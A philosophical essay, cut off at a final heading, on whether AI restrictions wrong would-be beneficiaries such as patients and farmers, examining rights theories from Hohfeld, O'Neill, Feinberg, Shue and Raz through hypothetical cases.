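# Who, if anyone, owes people the benefits of AI

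## The claim that restricting AI wrongs its beneficiaries

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence by capping the size of the models that companies train, requiring models to pass a safety test before release, or ordering companies to stop for a time. Training is the long, expensive computation that turns data into a working AI system. Here, an *AI restriction* is any rule or halt by which a public body delays or limits the training or release of AI systems. If a company decides by itself to stop, that is a *voluntary stop*. Supporters of restrictions usually cite grave dangers, such as viruses engineered with AI's help or AI systems that escape human control. Opponents cite AI's potential benefits, such as medicines, cheaper goods and better schooling.

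Some opponents of restrictions argue that holding AI back wrongs its *beneficiaries*, the people who would gain in health or income from a system that a restriction delays or prevents, chiefly patients and the poor. A restriction is a mistake if its losses exceed its gains, but to show that it wrongs a person, one has to show that somebody owed that person something and failed to provide it. The people who make this argument have mostly not said who that is.

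### Who makes the charge

The best-known version comes from the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he thinks present medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

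A murderer breaches a duty owed to the victim, so the word "murder" implies a claim about rights, and Andreessen offers no argument for that claim. He comes closest when he calls intelligence "the birthright of humanity", but it is hard to say who would have to provide a birthright that belongs to the whole species. Much of the manifesto implies that nobody owes anyone the benefits of technology. Andreessen argues that benefits reach people through trade between willing buyers and sellers, and he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it generates while the other 98% flows to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", but philanthropists give what they do not owe. On this view, a laboratory that never gets round to curing a disease has wronged nobody, and only people who obstruct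 the laboratory can be accused of murder.

The charge returned in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on his own industry to slow down. He proposed three steps, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026): permanent, employee-level access for independent evaluators, coordination on safety standards between firms in democratic countries, and international cooperation on the risks. He granted in the essay that not developing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. He also wrote, in an essay that accompanied a legislative proposal from Anthropic, that regulating a product can "directly reduce" the good it does.

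A column on the conservative site Townhall (2026) replied on behalf of patients that a slowdown "could cause patient harm" through missed insights and late diagnoses. The columnist cited the 1,614 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by June 2026, and an estimate that broader use of AI might save American healthcare $200–360 billion a year. The columnist also cited a finding that in a single month a quarter of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, suffered some harm, 43% of which reviewers judged preventable.

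Most of this argument doesn't apply to the proposal it criticises. The authorised devices are specialised tools that already exist, and slowing the development of the most capable general-purpose systems (*frontier models*) would leave those tools on the market. The same columnist complains that the debate lumps all kinds of AI together. The figures on hospital harm show that care is often bad, but not how much of the harm AI would have prevented. A better example in the column is an OpenAI case study of a frontier model used in antibiotic discovery, since a halt would delay that model's successors.

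PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026) gives the economic version of the claim. It quotes Michael Brickman, policy director at the Cicero Institute, who expects AI to "drive down the cost of everything", including farm goods, and to give every pupil a personal tutor whatever the family's means. The article's own writer has reluctantly concluded that a slowdown or even a pause may be necessary. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), posted by wolajacy on the forum LessWrong, counts everyone as a beneficiary, arguing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The post ranks a future without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) below a moderate risk of extinction. It also gives a reason to fear that a pause would outlast its official term: progress depends in the short run on investors' momentum, and restarting will be difficult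 once that is gone.

Other opponents argue that restrictions would not work, and make no appeal to beneficiaries. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty to slow AI would fail, and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. There were five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified that treaty, and four more countries have built the bomb since. Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the technology company Cognizant, writes in its *AI Builder Brief* (2026) that slowing the frontier "won't make us safer". If they are right, a restriction is futile, but it may still wrong no one.

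The literature against slowing AI mostly discusses lives, cures and prices, and almost never mentions rights. The exception is one sentence in the Townhall column, "We should be free to choose AI tools", which is at least the beginning of an argument for a right to be left alone.

### From lives lost to rights violated

What would the language of rights add? An argument from lives lost has to count lives on both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's halt delays cures that would have saved one million people, and that eight billion people are alive. The halt still saves more lives than it costs, in expectation, if it lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by more than 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is one chance in 8,000. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the whole risk above 10% within the next decade, as LBC reports. One can think that figure wildly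 too high and still see the difficulty for Andreessen: "this will cost lives" is where the sum begins. (Nick Bostrom's work on the cost of delay belongs to the later question of whether such benefits can override duties of safety.)

If patients had a right to AI's benefits, a regulator could not justify withholding them simply by showing that doing so produces more good overall. Similarly, surgeons may not take the organs of one healthy visitor to save five patients, because the visitor has a right over his own body. Patients with a right to AI's benefits would also be entitled to complain on their own behalf, to demand an apology or compensation, and to release the regulator from its duty if they chose. But the fact that a policy leaves patients worse off does not establish that they have such a right. The last baker on a street leaves customers worse off by retiring, but does not wrong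 them.

These advantages come with a burden of proof. The opponent of restrictions must say what people have a right to and who has the corresponding duty.

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, declares that everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". In Article 15(1)(b) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, the states that join recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Lawyers call this the *right to science*. Both texts assign the right to everyone, but the line from the Declaration does not specify who must fulfil it. The Covenant does involve states, and the discussion of whether states owe people the benefits of AI covers what it requires of them.

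### Ana and Joseph

Two hypothetical cases help test the argument. Ana has a fatal disease with no treatment. A more capable model might help researchers find one, but any treatment would still have to go through laboratory work, clinical trials and approval. Joseph farms a small plot and sells part of the crop. Cheap AI advice by telephone about when to sow and how to identify pests would raise his income. A public body orders a twelve-month halt on frontier training, which delays both benefits by a year. Ana dies during that year, and Joseph's income stays the same.

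The case is deliberately favourable to the charge, because the halt is stricter than much of what people have proposed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who signed a 2026 letter in favour of "pacing", as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The halt is closer to what the US senator Bernie Sanders has demanded. According to the Free Beacon, he told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and threatened action in the Senate if they did not.

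Joseph's loss also depends on more assumptions than Ana's. The example assumes that the halt would delay the advice and that Joseph would gain from that advice on balance. But advice for smallholders may need a modest model in the right language more than it needs the next frontier system. Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, reports that India's technology ministry sees no reason to pause, because Indian work centres on applications and models for domestic needs and is not at the frontier. Joseph could perhaps get his adviser even while frontier development is halted. And if Brickman is right that AI will push down the price of farm goods, Joseph would be among those who lose, because he sells crops.

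With these assumptions, the charge at its strongest runs as follows for Ana (Joseph's version differs only in the benefit):

- P1: Ana has a right to share in the benefits of science, and a cure for her disease would be such a benefit.
- P2: A developer is willing to train a model that has a real chance of leading to the cure in time.
- P3: A public body knows this and stops the developer, and Ana loses that chance.
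- P4: Anyone who knowingly keeps a person from something she has a right to wrongs her, unless a weightier duty justifies it.
- Conclusion: Unless such a duty justifies the halt, the public body wrongs Ana.

This version is attractive because Ana seems to ask for so little. She asks only that officials not interfere, and doesn't require anyone to pay or do research. But P1 is about a right *to a benefit*, while P3 is about interference *with a developer*. Whether interfering with a developer violates a right to the benefit depends on what kind of right it is.

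### Hohfeld's four pairs

The standard tool for this job comes from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who complained in 1913 that lawyers used "a right" for four different legal positions and drew bad inferences as a result. He paired each position with a corresponding one held by another person, so that each pair describes one relation between two people from both sides.

Suppose Lena lends Tom forty euros until Friday. Lena has a *claim* against Tom that he repay her, and Tom, the *duty-bearer*, has a *duty* to Lena to repay. *Correlativity* is the thesis that the claim and the duty are the same fact described in two ways, so neither exists without the other.

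*Liberty and no-claim.* Two passengers are walking towards the only free seat in a train carriage with no reservations. Each has a liberty to take it, since neither owes the other a duty to leave it empty, and so each has no claim that the other stay standing. (Hohfeld called these a "privilege" and a "no-right".) The passenger who arrives second is therefore not wronged by losing the seat.

*Power and liability.* The owner of a bicycle can give it to her nephew, and strangers then need his permission to ride it. She has a power because she can change who owes what to whom. He has a liability, which in Hohfeld's vocabulary means only that her act can change his position, and in this case he is glad of it.

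*Immunity and disability.* The owner's neighbour cannot give her bicycle away, whatever he announces or signs. His lack of power to do so is called a disability, and her corresponding protection against him is called an immunity.

The first two pairs matter most here, and they can be defined exactly. Let φ be some action. Then x has a claim against y that y do φ exactly when y owes x a duty to do φ. And x has a liberty towards y to do φ exactly when x does *not* owe y a duty to refrain from φ.

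It follows that nobody can violate a liberty as such, because a violation is a breach of duty and a liberty imposes no duty on anyone. But a public body can end a liberty by using a power. An order to halt gives the developer a duty to refrain from training that it did not have before. If the legislature never gave the public body that power, the body has a disability, the developer has an immunity, and the order has no legal effect. Hohfeld wrote about law, but philosophers also apply his scheme to moral relations. The charge about beneficiaries is a moral one, since a legally valid order may still wrong somebody.

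### Four relations inside one sentence

"The halt violates rights" can now mean at least four things.

- The developer has a liberty to train: it owes nobody a duty to refrain.
- The developer has a claim that no one stop it: others, public bodies included, owe the developer a duty not to prevent the training.
- Ana has a claim that someone provide the benefit: some agent owes Ana a duty to supply it.
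- Ana has a claim that no one block a willing provider: others owe Ana a duty not to get in the way of somebody who wants to help her.

Only two of these claims are Ana's. Her claim to provision would be a *right to goods or services*, which requires someone to supply something. Her claim against blocking would be a *right to non-interference*, which requires others to refrain from something. An opponent of the halt who has established only the developer's liberty or claim has not yet shown that Ana has either right.

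A developer's liberty to train a model means only that it has no duty to refrain. It does not follow that anyone has a duty to provide Ana with the benefits, or that a regulator owes her a duty not to interfere. Suppose the developer abandons the training run because its investors have lost interest. Ana is just as ill as under the official halt, and she dies on the same day. If her claim to provision followed from the developer's liberty to train, the developer would have wronged her by stopping, even though in the ordinary case it is equally at liberty not to train.

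The developer's liberty conflicts with a patient's right to treatment. If the developer had a duty to provide Ana's treatment, it would lose part of its liberty, since it could no longer stop when it pleased or spend its computing power on something more profitable. Someone who defends both the freedom of AI companies and the rights of patients may therefore be making conflicting demands.

The developer's claim not to be stopped looks like a more promising basis for Ana's claim because it binds the public body, but the body owes that duty to the developer. Similarly, an inspector who shuts a bakery without good reason wrongs the baker. If the baker accepts a settlement, her complaint ends, and a customer who wanted rolls cannot revive it for her. A developer could likewise consent to a halt, perhaps because it would like its competitors to stop as well. It would then have no complaint, but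 its consent could not cancel any claim Ana had, since only she can waive what others owe her. Any claim of hers therefore needs a separate basis.

Society may well protect free research largely because people like Ana gain from it, but it does not follow that the developer's claim is in some sense hers. The reason for giving somebody a claim does not settle who holds it. Many legal systems, for example, let journalists protect their sources because the public gains from a well-informed press, yet a reader has no standing to complain when a journalist decides to name a source.

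Ana's claim against blocking probably has an independent ground in some cases. The Townhall columnist's request that people "be free to choose AI tools" concerns the patient's own interest in deciding about her body and treatment. A law that forbade Ana to consult an existing medical model whose owner wants to sell to her would interfere with something *she* is trying to do. The halt on training affects her less directly. It leaves every tool on the market alone and stops developers from building a system that somebody might later use in research, which might yield a drug that somebody might then offer to her. The central difficulty in asking whether a regulator wrongs the people its restrictions leave unhelped is whether a willing provider that remote is enough to support such a claim.

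The split affects the quarrel of September 2026. To the extent that Amodei proposes that companies slow themselves down, he is proposing voluntary stops or something close to them, so no public body would be blocking a willing provider. A patient who says that such a slowdown wrongs her has to rely on the claim to provision, and say that Anthropic or some other agent owes her the benefit. Andreessen's picture of philanthropic markets excludes such a claim.

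### Perfect and imperfect duties

The claim that somebody ought to help Ana and Joseph can be put more gently, as an imperfect duty. Moral philosophers since Kant have distinguished perfect from imperfect duties in several ways, but here the difference is how much discretion they leave the agent. A *perfect duty* fixes what the agent must do and for whom. If Tom owes Lena forty euros by Friday, he may not give the money to a needier creditor instead. An *imperfect duty*, such as the duty to help people in need, is also binding but lets the agent choose whom to help, how and when. A rich woman who never gives anything to anyone acts wrongly, but if she supports a hospice in Lisbon, she has not taken money that belonged to a shelter in Porto.

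In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill used this distinction to separate justice from the rest of morality, because only a perfect duty gives some particular person a right. A developer with a powerful model may well have an imperfect duty to do good with it. If it uses the model to fight malaria and never works on Ana's disease, it has done its duty, and she has no complaint. Joseph's position is even weaker in one respect, because several hundred million smallholders could use the same advice and nothing singles him out. If the developer helps no one, it acts wrongly but doesn't wrong Ana or Joseph in particular, so an imperfect duty can't support the original charge. A duty to help people like Ana becomes a duty owed to Ana only when it is settled who must do what for whom, leaving the developer no discretion. Onora O'Neill argues that until this is settled, there is no right to goods or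 services at all.

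## O'Neill's argument that a right needs an assigned duty

People often declare rights without saying who has to fulfil them. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg named this usage and partly defended it in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970). He imagines a world, Nowheresville, whose inhabitants are kind and do their duty but have no rights. When others treat them badly, they don't complain, because they have no notion that anyone owes them anything. Feinberg thinks they lack the practice of claiming, or demanding something from someone as one's due. He therefore defines a right as a claim against someone that people should recognise as valid under legal rules or moral principles.

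Needs do not fit this definition well. Young people everywhere need a balanced diet and an education, but many places do not have enough of either. Feinberg says that in such cases, perhaps no particular people can plausibly have a duty to supply what is missing. He finds it odd to say that everyone, including people in pre-industrial societies, has the Universal Declaration's right to "periodic holidays with pay".

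Even so, Feinberg has "a certain sympathy with the manifesto writers", his term for people who present basic needs as human rights. He accepts a special "manifesto sense" of "right", in which someone can have a right without anyone having a matching duty. He argues that an unmet need gives a person a kind of claim "against the world, even if against no one in particular". By "claim" he means a case that deserves a hearing, which is looser than Hohfeld's sense. He calls such needs "permanent possibilities of rights", the seed from which actual rights grow. He thinks people exaggerate when they speak as though those rights already existed, but he forgives them because they want governments to take the needs seriously now.

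Ana and Joseph both have manifesto rights in this sense. Ana's illness is a reason for governments to pay for research, and Joseph's poverty is a reason to get him good advice. But neither could use such a right to accuse anyone. If Ana's right holds against no one in particular, no one in particular violates it when she dies. Feinberg's account is therefore not enough to support the charge of murder that some opponents of AI restrictions make.

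Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher in the Kantian tradition, makes the same observation but is much less forgiving. In her Holberg lecture, *Justice without Ethics* (2017), she says it is no wonder that some people thought the rights declared in 1948 were "merely manifesto rights", without a clear practical meaning. In *The Dark Side of Human Rights*, a lecture published in 2005, she speaks instead of "aspirational" rights, and argues that if a right is only an aspiration, nobody is at fault when it goes unmet and nobody owes redress. Feinberg likes the rhetoric because it draws attention to needs, but O'Neill objects that it leaves unclear who has to do anything about them.

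O'Neill doesn't deny that people ought to help. In a comment published by the Judicial Power Project, which studies the powers of the British courts, she complains that the human rights declarations and covenants put the people who claim rights before the people who must act, and ignore imperfect duties such as generosity. In *Global justice* (2004), she makes her objection on behalf of the poor. She thinks nobody takes their rights seriously unless there are matching obligations that someone can carry out.

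### The argument in steps

O'Neill has made the argument in several works since the 1990s, and philosophers call it the claimability objection. With its premises spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A right is one side of a relation, and the other side is an obligation. Nobody has a right to something unless someone has an obligation to respect or provide it.
2. A right to non-interference puts everyone under an obligation to refrain. Whoever interferes violates the right, and this is so before any institution exists.
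3. A universal right to goods or services puts no identifiable agent under an obligation to provide them until an institution assigns that obligation.
4. So if a person goes without, and no institution has assigned the obligation, no agent has violated a right of that person's.
5. Conclusion: until an institution assigns the obligation, people have no right to the goods or services.

O'Neill's argument starts from Hohfeld's principle that one person's right implies someone else's duty. If Ana has a right to a cure, somebody must owe her the cure or some effort to find it.

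The premise about non-interference gives each person duties towards every other person alive. Feinberg sees no paradox in this, because even if he has duties towards hundreds of millions of people, he can discharge them all at once "simply by minding my own business". A thief who takes Ana's painkillers wrongs her, and so does a neighbour who drives his cattle through Joseph's crop wrong him. Neither Ana nor Joseph needs a police force or a constitution to identify who did it. O'Neill calls such rights "liberty rights", though in Hohfeld's scheme they are claims, not liberties.

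The argument depends mostly on its premise about goods and services. In *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, Collins (2016) considers three ways the matching obligation could bind everyone too. If each agent owed food, medicine or advice to every person who lacks it, no agent could deliver that, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If each agent owed these things only to certain people, such as family, Joseph's sister might owe him help with his farm, but other farmers have no relatives who could help, so this can't be a right that everyone has. If agents could choose whom to help, their duty would be imperfect, and Joseph would have no complaint against a foundation that pays for telephone advice in the next province.

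Ana's case is harder still, because nobody can give her a treatment that doesn't exist. At most, someone could owe her an attempt to develop one, through money for research, computing time or a place in a trial. Someone would then have to decide which laboratory must make the attempt, how much it must spend, and whether her disease comes before others that might be cured with the same resources.

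If Joseph's government ran an advisory service with one officer for each district, and his officer stayed at home all season, Joseph would know whom to complain about. Without such a service, he can list those who might have advised him, including his government, the telephone company, an agricultural charity and an AI developer on another continent. Each can answer that it had no more reason to advise him than the others did. Collins adds a practical test: the holder of a human right should be able to force the duty-bearer to deliver or pay compensation. Joseph cannot do this, because he has no identified duty-bearer to take to court.

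O'Neill's defenders don't always distinguish between whether a duty has a determinate bearer and whether anyone knows who the bearer is. Rettig (2022), in *Defending the “claimability objection” from non-conventional arguments*, states her condition as a requirement that the duty-bearer be sufficiently determined, and explains this as a requirement that it be sufficiently clear against whom a person makes the claim. But if a driver runs Joseph over and escapes, the driver has violated his right even if nobody ever finds out who it was, so ignorance of the culprit can't show that there was no right. The argument is better put in terms of whether there is a duty-bearer to discover. A detective who knew every fact about the accident could name the driver, but no amount of information would let the detective name the person who failed to send Joseph his advice, because many people could have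 sent it and none of them had to.

O'Neill's reason for doubting such rights also differs from Feinberg's. Feinberg worried about scarcity, which AI's supporters often promise to end. Once an AI adviser exists, serving one more farmer might cost almost nothing, which would largely remove Feinberg's worry. But somebody would still have to build a version in Joseph's language, check it against local soils and pests, and keep it running when it stopped making money. Until it is settled who must do this, O'Neill's objection applies to cheap goods as much as to scarce ones.

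### Treaties and second-order duties

In the 2005 lecture, O'Neill rejects the reply that states have already taken on the obligations by signing human rights treaties. If the obligations exist independently of the treaties, she argues, defenders of the rights still have to say who bears them. If the treaties create the obligations, the matching rights are special rights, which people have under a particular agreement, much as members of a club have rights under its rules. They are not the universal rights set out in the declarations.

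Suppose Joseph's state has ratified the 1966 Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights and Ana's has not. Both need help, but only Joseph can point to a commitment by his state. In the Holberg lecture, O'Neill describes people in Ana's position as left "in limbo". Ratification by every state would not fully answer O'Neill. Everyone would then have the right, but Ana would have it because her state had ratified the Covenant, not simply because she is a human being.

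The dilemma perhaps doesn't matter very much for patients and farmers. Ana would surely be glad of an enforceable right under a treaty, and wouldn't mind that philosophers classed it as special. The dilemma does more damage to the charge against AI restrictions. Andreessen accuses anyone who slows AI down, anywhere, but a treaty right supports a complaint only against the parties to that treaty, and only about what they agreed to do.

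O'Neill also argues that states that join the Covenant take on a *second-order duty*, a duty to see that others carry out their duties. In Article 2, each state promises to do as much as its resources allow towards "achieving progressively the full realisation" of the rights. She reads this as a promise to build institutions and delegate tasks so that others will carry out the *first-order duty* of supplying the food, the medicine or the advice. Those others may be people and organisations that nobody has yet identified, and some may not exist yet.

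If Joseph's state belongs to the Covenant, it might meet its duty by training advisory officers or paying a company to adapt a model, and it would breach that duty by doing nothing. But this duty gives Joseph only a right to have the state make arrangements. The right to share in the benefits of science sounds like a right to the benefits themselves, and no one has yet been identified who owes him those. O'Neill therefore argues that even where a treaty is in force, the duties it creates do not match the rights proclaimed in the Universal Declaration.

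This last step is less secure than the dilemma. A second-order duty can be so demanding that the difference hardly matters to the person owed it. Parents who must ensure that their child eats may hire a cook, but if the cook doesn't turn up and the child goes hungry, the parents are to blame. If Joseph's state had a duty of that kind, he could hold it responsible for every season without advice. The distinction matters under the Covenant because its member states promised something weaker. A state can keep that promise by taking reasonable steps within its means, even if Joseph goes without advice for years.

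By 2017 O'Neill gives the Covenants more credit, calling them "clearly an advance" on the Declaration and saying they went some way towards answering the complaint about manifesto rights. By then she worries about whether states are still the right agents. She describes 1966 as a high point of state power, when empires were breaking up into independent countries that seemed able to govern within their borders. Since then globalisation has made many states less able to secure rights, because powerful organisations outside their control affect what they can do. Joseph's government, for instance, may be unable to make a foreign developer adapt its model to his language. In the essay collection *Justice Across Boundaries*, O'Neill argues that competent agents other than states can also have obligations of justice, which at least leaves open whether an AI company could be one of them.

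### Shue's objection

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue had already attacked the sharp contrast between leaving people alone and providing for them. He argues that people who demand a right to physical security want protection against assault, as well as restraint from others. That protection takes police, courts, prisons and the taxes to pay for them, and somebody has to assign the duties involved. If there can be no right to food because it depends on costly duties that an institution must allocate, there should be no right to security either, and hardly anyone accepts that.

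O'Neill concedes part of this. She says in the Holberg lecture that duties to enforce or protect liberty rights must fall on specific agents, and she cites Shue's own book for the general point that such duties need allocating. But she concedes this only for enforcement, since the duty not to injure or coerce others already falls on everyone.

Collins makes the same reply more clearly by separating what a right requires in the first instance from what it requires once someone breaks it or is about to. Suppose a man robs Joseph on the road home from market, in a district without police. The robber wrongs Joseph whatever the local institutions are like. Whether anybody else wrongs him by leaving the road unguarded depends on whose job it was to guard it. Protection is as hard to claim as food, since no single agent could protect everyone, but Joseph still has a claim against the robber. In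 the case of the missing advice, there is nobody comparable for him to have a claim against.

Shue would resist the asymmetry between rights to security and rights to food because of how he defines a right. For him, a moral right gives people grounds to demand that society guarantee their actual enjoyment of something against the usual threats to it. A person on a road full of robbers has no security if all she has is a claim that they refrain from robbing her. On this definition, both kinds of right depend on assigned duties. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "a right" means. Shue's definition explains well why an unprotected claim is worth so little to Joseph. But the charge against AI restrictions is that someone wronged the beneficiaries. That charge requires a particular agent who breached a duty, and a justified demand on society at large doesn't identify one.

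Shue's book also contains a stronger objection to O'Neill's division. He argues that every basic right brings three types of duty: to avoid depriving people of something, to protect them from deprivation, and to aid those who have been deprived. In a line that Rettig quotes, he says the duties that go with subsistence include one "not to eliminate a person's only available means of subsistence". Rettig observes that if Susan deliberately destroys Jack's only source of food, we can say that she violates his right to socioeconomic goods. No institution has to assign her that duty. A right to food therefore includes a duty that binds everyone, just as a right to security includes duties that institutions must allocate. O'Neill's line is better drawn between duties to refrain and duties to provide, and most important rights involve both.

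This gives Joseph slightly more than O'Neill's argument first allowed. A landowner who diverts the stream that waters Joseph's plot violates his right to subsistence, even where no court would hear the case. But the telephone adviser doesn't exist yet and Joseph doesn't rely on it to live, so another year without it doesn't reduce his means of subsistence. A halt that switched off an adviser he already relied on would be closer to diverting the stream.

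### Abstract rights

Etinson (2013), in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, argues that O'Neill's version of the objection is too narrow. He says that whether people can claim a right depends on more than identifying who has the duty, so the objection applies most naturally to abstract rights, not welfare rights. For example, a right to privacy passes O'Neill's test because everyone has a duty to respect it. But knowing that an employer has this duty doesn't settle whether reading emails that staff send from the office violates it. A right to a service can be easier to claim. If a local clinic must give every two-year-old a free measles vaccination, parents know exactly what to ask for and whom to ask.

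A right to "the benefits of AI" is extremely abstract. If a legislature gave Ana's health ministry the duty to fulfil it, the ministry would still have to work out whether it owed her a cure, a place in a trial, access to a medical chatbot or a share of the research budget, and by what date. O'Neill could accept this point, since her own question of who ought to do what for whom includes what is owed. Etinson has shown that she should ask what is owed under grand declarations of every kind.

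Still, not knowing who has a duty is worse than being vague about what it requires. Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, discusses the objection that a broad right, such as the right to security, matches no single duty because it generates many, including duties not to assault or imprison. He replies that we should describe the right and the duty equally broadly. The general right to security then matches a general duty not to undermine it, and the narrower right against assault matches the duty not to assault. He suggests that people overlook this because they like to proclaim rights in broad terms but want to know their duties in detail. If he is right, Ana's vague right against the ministry would match an equally vague duty, which the ministry could breach, for example, by never looking into her disease. If nobody has the duty, nobody is at fault even when her disease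 is ignored completely.

Even a vague right to non-interference can be clearly violated. People may disagree about whether an employer who reads office email invades an employee's privacy, but a burglar who reads Ana's diary plainly invades hers. But if no one has a duty to provide AI's benefits, no one clearly violates Ana's right to them, however ill she becomes.

Etinson also doubts whether rights need to be claimable at all. Philosophers who ground rights in people's interests have their own reasons to doubt this, and if they are correct, O'Neill's opening premise is false in the form she needs.

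Even if the premise holds, O'Neill's conclusion needs correcting. Everyone can owe everyone else a duty to refrain from something, but something must single out who has to provide a particular good. O'Neill looks mainly to institutions for this, but a promise can do it too. If a research hospital had promised Ana a place in a trial of a drug designed with AI, giving the place to somebody else would wrong her, with or without a treaty. Nobody has made her such a promise about the model whose training the halt interrupts.

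## Replies that a right can exist before its duties are assigned

Many of O'Neill's critics accept that nobody has yet settled who must provide food, medicine or AI to the people who lack them, but deny that those people therefore have no right to them. On their view, rights come first, and people work out the duties afterwards. If so, Ana and Joseph might already have a right to AI's benefits.

A reply of this kind could succeed against O'Neill and still fail to show that a halt wrongs anyone, because it could establish any of three quite different things:

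- A claim to a particular system by a date. Some agent owes Ana a model that could advance research on her disease, or owes Joseph a working telephone adviser, before the year is out.
- A claim that somebody build institutions. Some agents owe it to Ana and Joseph to set up arrangements, such as a research fund or an advisory service, which would then settle who provides what.
- A weighty interest with no claim. Ana's survival and Joseph's income should count heavily when people decide what to do, but nobody owes either of them anything in particular.

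The charge holds only if people have a claim to a system, or to something close to it. A twelve-month halt on training doesn't stop a ministry from creating a fund or hiring advisers, so it doesn't necessarily breach a claim to institutions. An interest that merely counts heavily can be outweighed by other interests without anyone being at fault.

### Rights as reasons for duties

Hohfeld treated a claim and its duty as one relation seen from two sides. In *The Nature of Rights*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988) puts the right first, as the reason for the duty. On his definition, a person has a right when, other things being equal, some interest of hers is "a sufficient reason for holding some other person(s) to be under a duty". Philosophers call this the *interest theory* of rights.

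The definition doesn't say who those other persons are. Raz thinks someone can know that every child has a right to education without knowing who has to provide it, though they then don't know everything that the right implies. The parents may be responsible first, with the community stepping in if they fail, or the community may be responsible from the start. Further principles of responsibility decide which.

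Raz adds that an old right can produce new duties when circumstances change, so the list of its duties is never closed. The right to political participation is not new, but it requires governments to publish their plans before deciding on them only in modern states, with their enormous bureaucracies. Raz's idea is probably the most useful one in the debate for people who want to claim AI's benefits, because it allows the rights in the Universal Declaration to produce duties involving technology that the delegates who adopted it in 1948 did not have in mind, such as language models. If an AI system became the best way to diagnose Ana's disease, her old right to medical care might give her health ministry a new duty to supply it.

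The theory gives less than it seems to, however. Raz allows people to be ignorant of who has the duty, but he doesn't allow that nobody has it. A right exists, on his account, only if a sound argument leads to it from the person's interest. Some of the further premises may have to explain why the interest bears on certain people, "so that they rather than others are obligated". If the argument can't justify placing anyone under any duty, there is no right. In the case of education, the candidates are few and each has a tie to the child, so the doubt is only about their order. Joseph's government has a tie to him, but the telephone company, the charity and the foreign developer mostly don't, and a premise that singled out one of them would have to come from somewhere else. (What a developer is *able* to do might supply it, which is a matter for the discussion of developers.)

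Two other conditions make it harder to show that Ana has a right. Raz accepts that an act can be good and praiseworthy without being a duty, and he says that an interest gives rise to a right only if the conduct required would make "a significant difference" to it. Ana's interest in staying alive is as weighty as any, but a training run would serve it only remotely. If, to use invented numbers, the run raised her chance of a cure in time from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, could that justify holding a company to a duty to spend a billion dollars?

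Counting the other patients' interests as well as Ana's might justify a duty to train the model, and arguments for AI's benefits usually do count them. But Cruft points out in *Human rights as rights* that on Raz's definition, the holder's interest has to justify the duty by itself, whether or not anybody else gains. Raz tries to accommodate rights that rest on the public good, such as a journalist's right to protect sources, by saying that the journalist's interest matters because it serves the public. Cruft calls this an admission of defeat, since an interest that needs support from the public's interests isn't sufficient. If he is right, the benefits to a million other patients can be an excellent reason to train the model without giving Ana a right to it. Raz does let groups hold rights that represent their members' cumulative interests, so patients might have such a right together. The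 complaint would then be the group's, and Ana's death alone would not violate the group's right.

Preda (2024) notes that, because of the phrase "other things being equal", even a weighty interest is a sufficient reason only when no competing consideration defeats it. In Raz's example, a person has a right to free speech but no right to libel others, because other people's interest in their reputation defeats the case for the freedom to libel them. Similarly, Ana could have a general right to share in the benefits of science but no right to a model whose training would gravely endanger other people. Supporters of her right to the model can't establish it before considering the dangers, since the dangers help determine whether she has it.

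This weakens the charge somewhat, since the language of rights was supposed to protect Ana from a simple count of lives. Raz denies that rights are trumps in this sense, because they rest on people's interests and so can't override every other consideration that does too. He does think that a duty, once it exists, replaces some of the reasons on the other side, which is still a kind of protection. But on the interest theory, much of the weighing happens before anyone has a right.

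John Tasioulas has developed the theory for human rights in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), which grounds them in universal human interests together with the dignity of being human, and describes a threshold at which these generate duties for every human being. According to *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, he is willing to give up claimability as a condition for a right to exist. Tasioulas (2007), in *The Moral Reality of Human Rights*, also quotes Thomas Nagel's view that moral rights depend on whether a decisive justification supports them, not on political recognition. This does not directly answer O'Neill, because Nagel is speaking there of forms of inviolability, of what others may not do to a person, and O'Neill agrees that such rights need no institutions.

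For goods and services, the threshold has to determine which rights exist. A duty to cure every fatal disease can't pass any sensible threshold, because nobody could carry it out, but a duty to look for cures might. Ana would then have a complaint if her health ministry had no arrangements for research into diseases like hers. Joseph could perhaps demand an advisory service from his government, but his interest is less likely to pass the threshold, because he wants a higher income and isn't starving.

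Raz's remarks about law support the same conclusion. He says the legal right to political participation in England gives Parliament and the courts a reason to impose a legal duty to publish plans, but doesn't show that the government already has one. Similarly, the right to science could give a legislature good reason to grant Joseph a claim to advice without being evidence that he already has it. An argument from Raz or Tasioulas to a claim to a particular system also needs the premises that a particular agent must build it by a certain date, and that neither the cost nor the danger defeats the case for holding that agent to it.

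### Duties on anyone able to help

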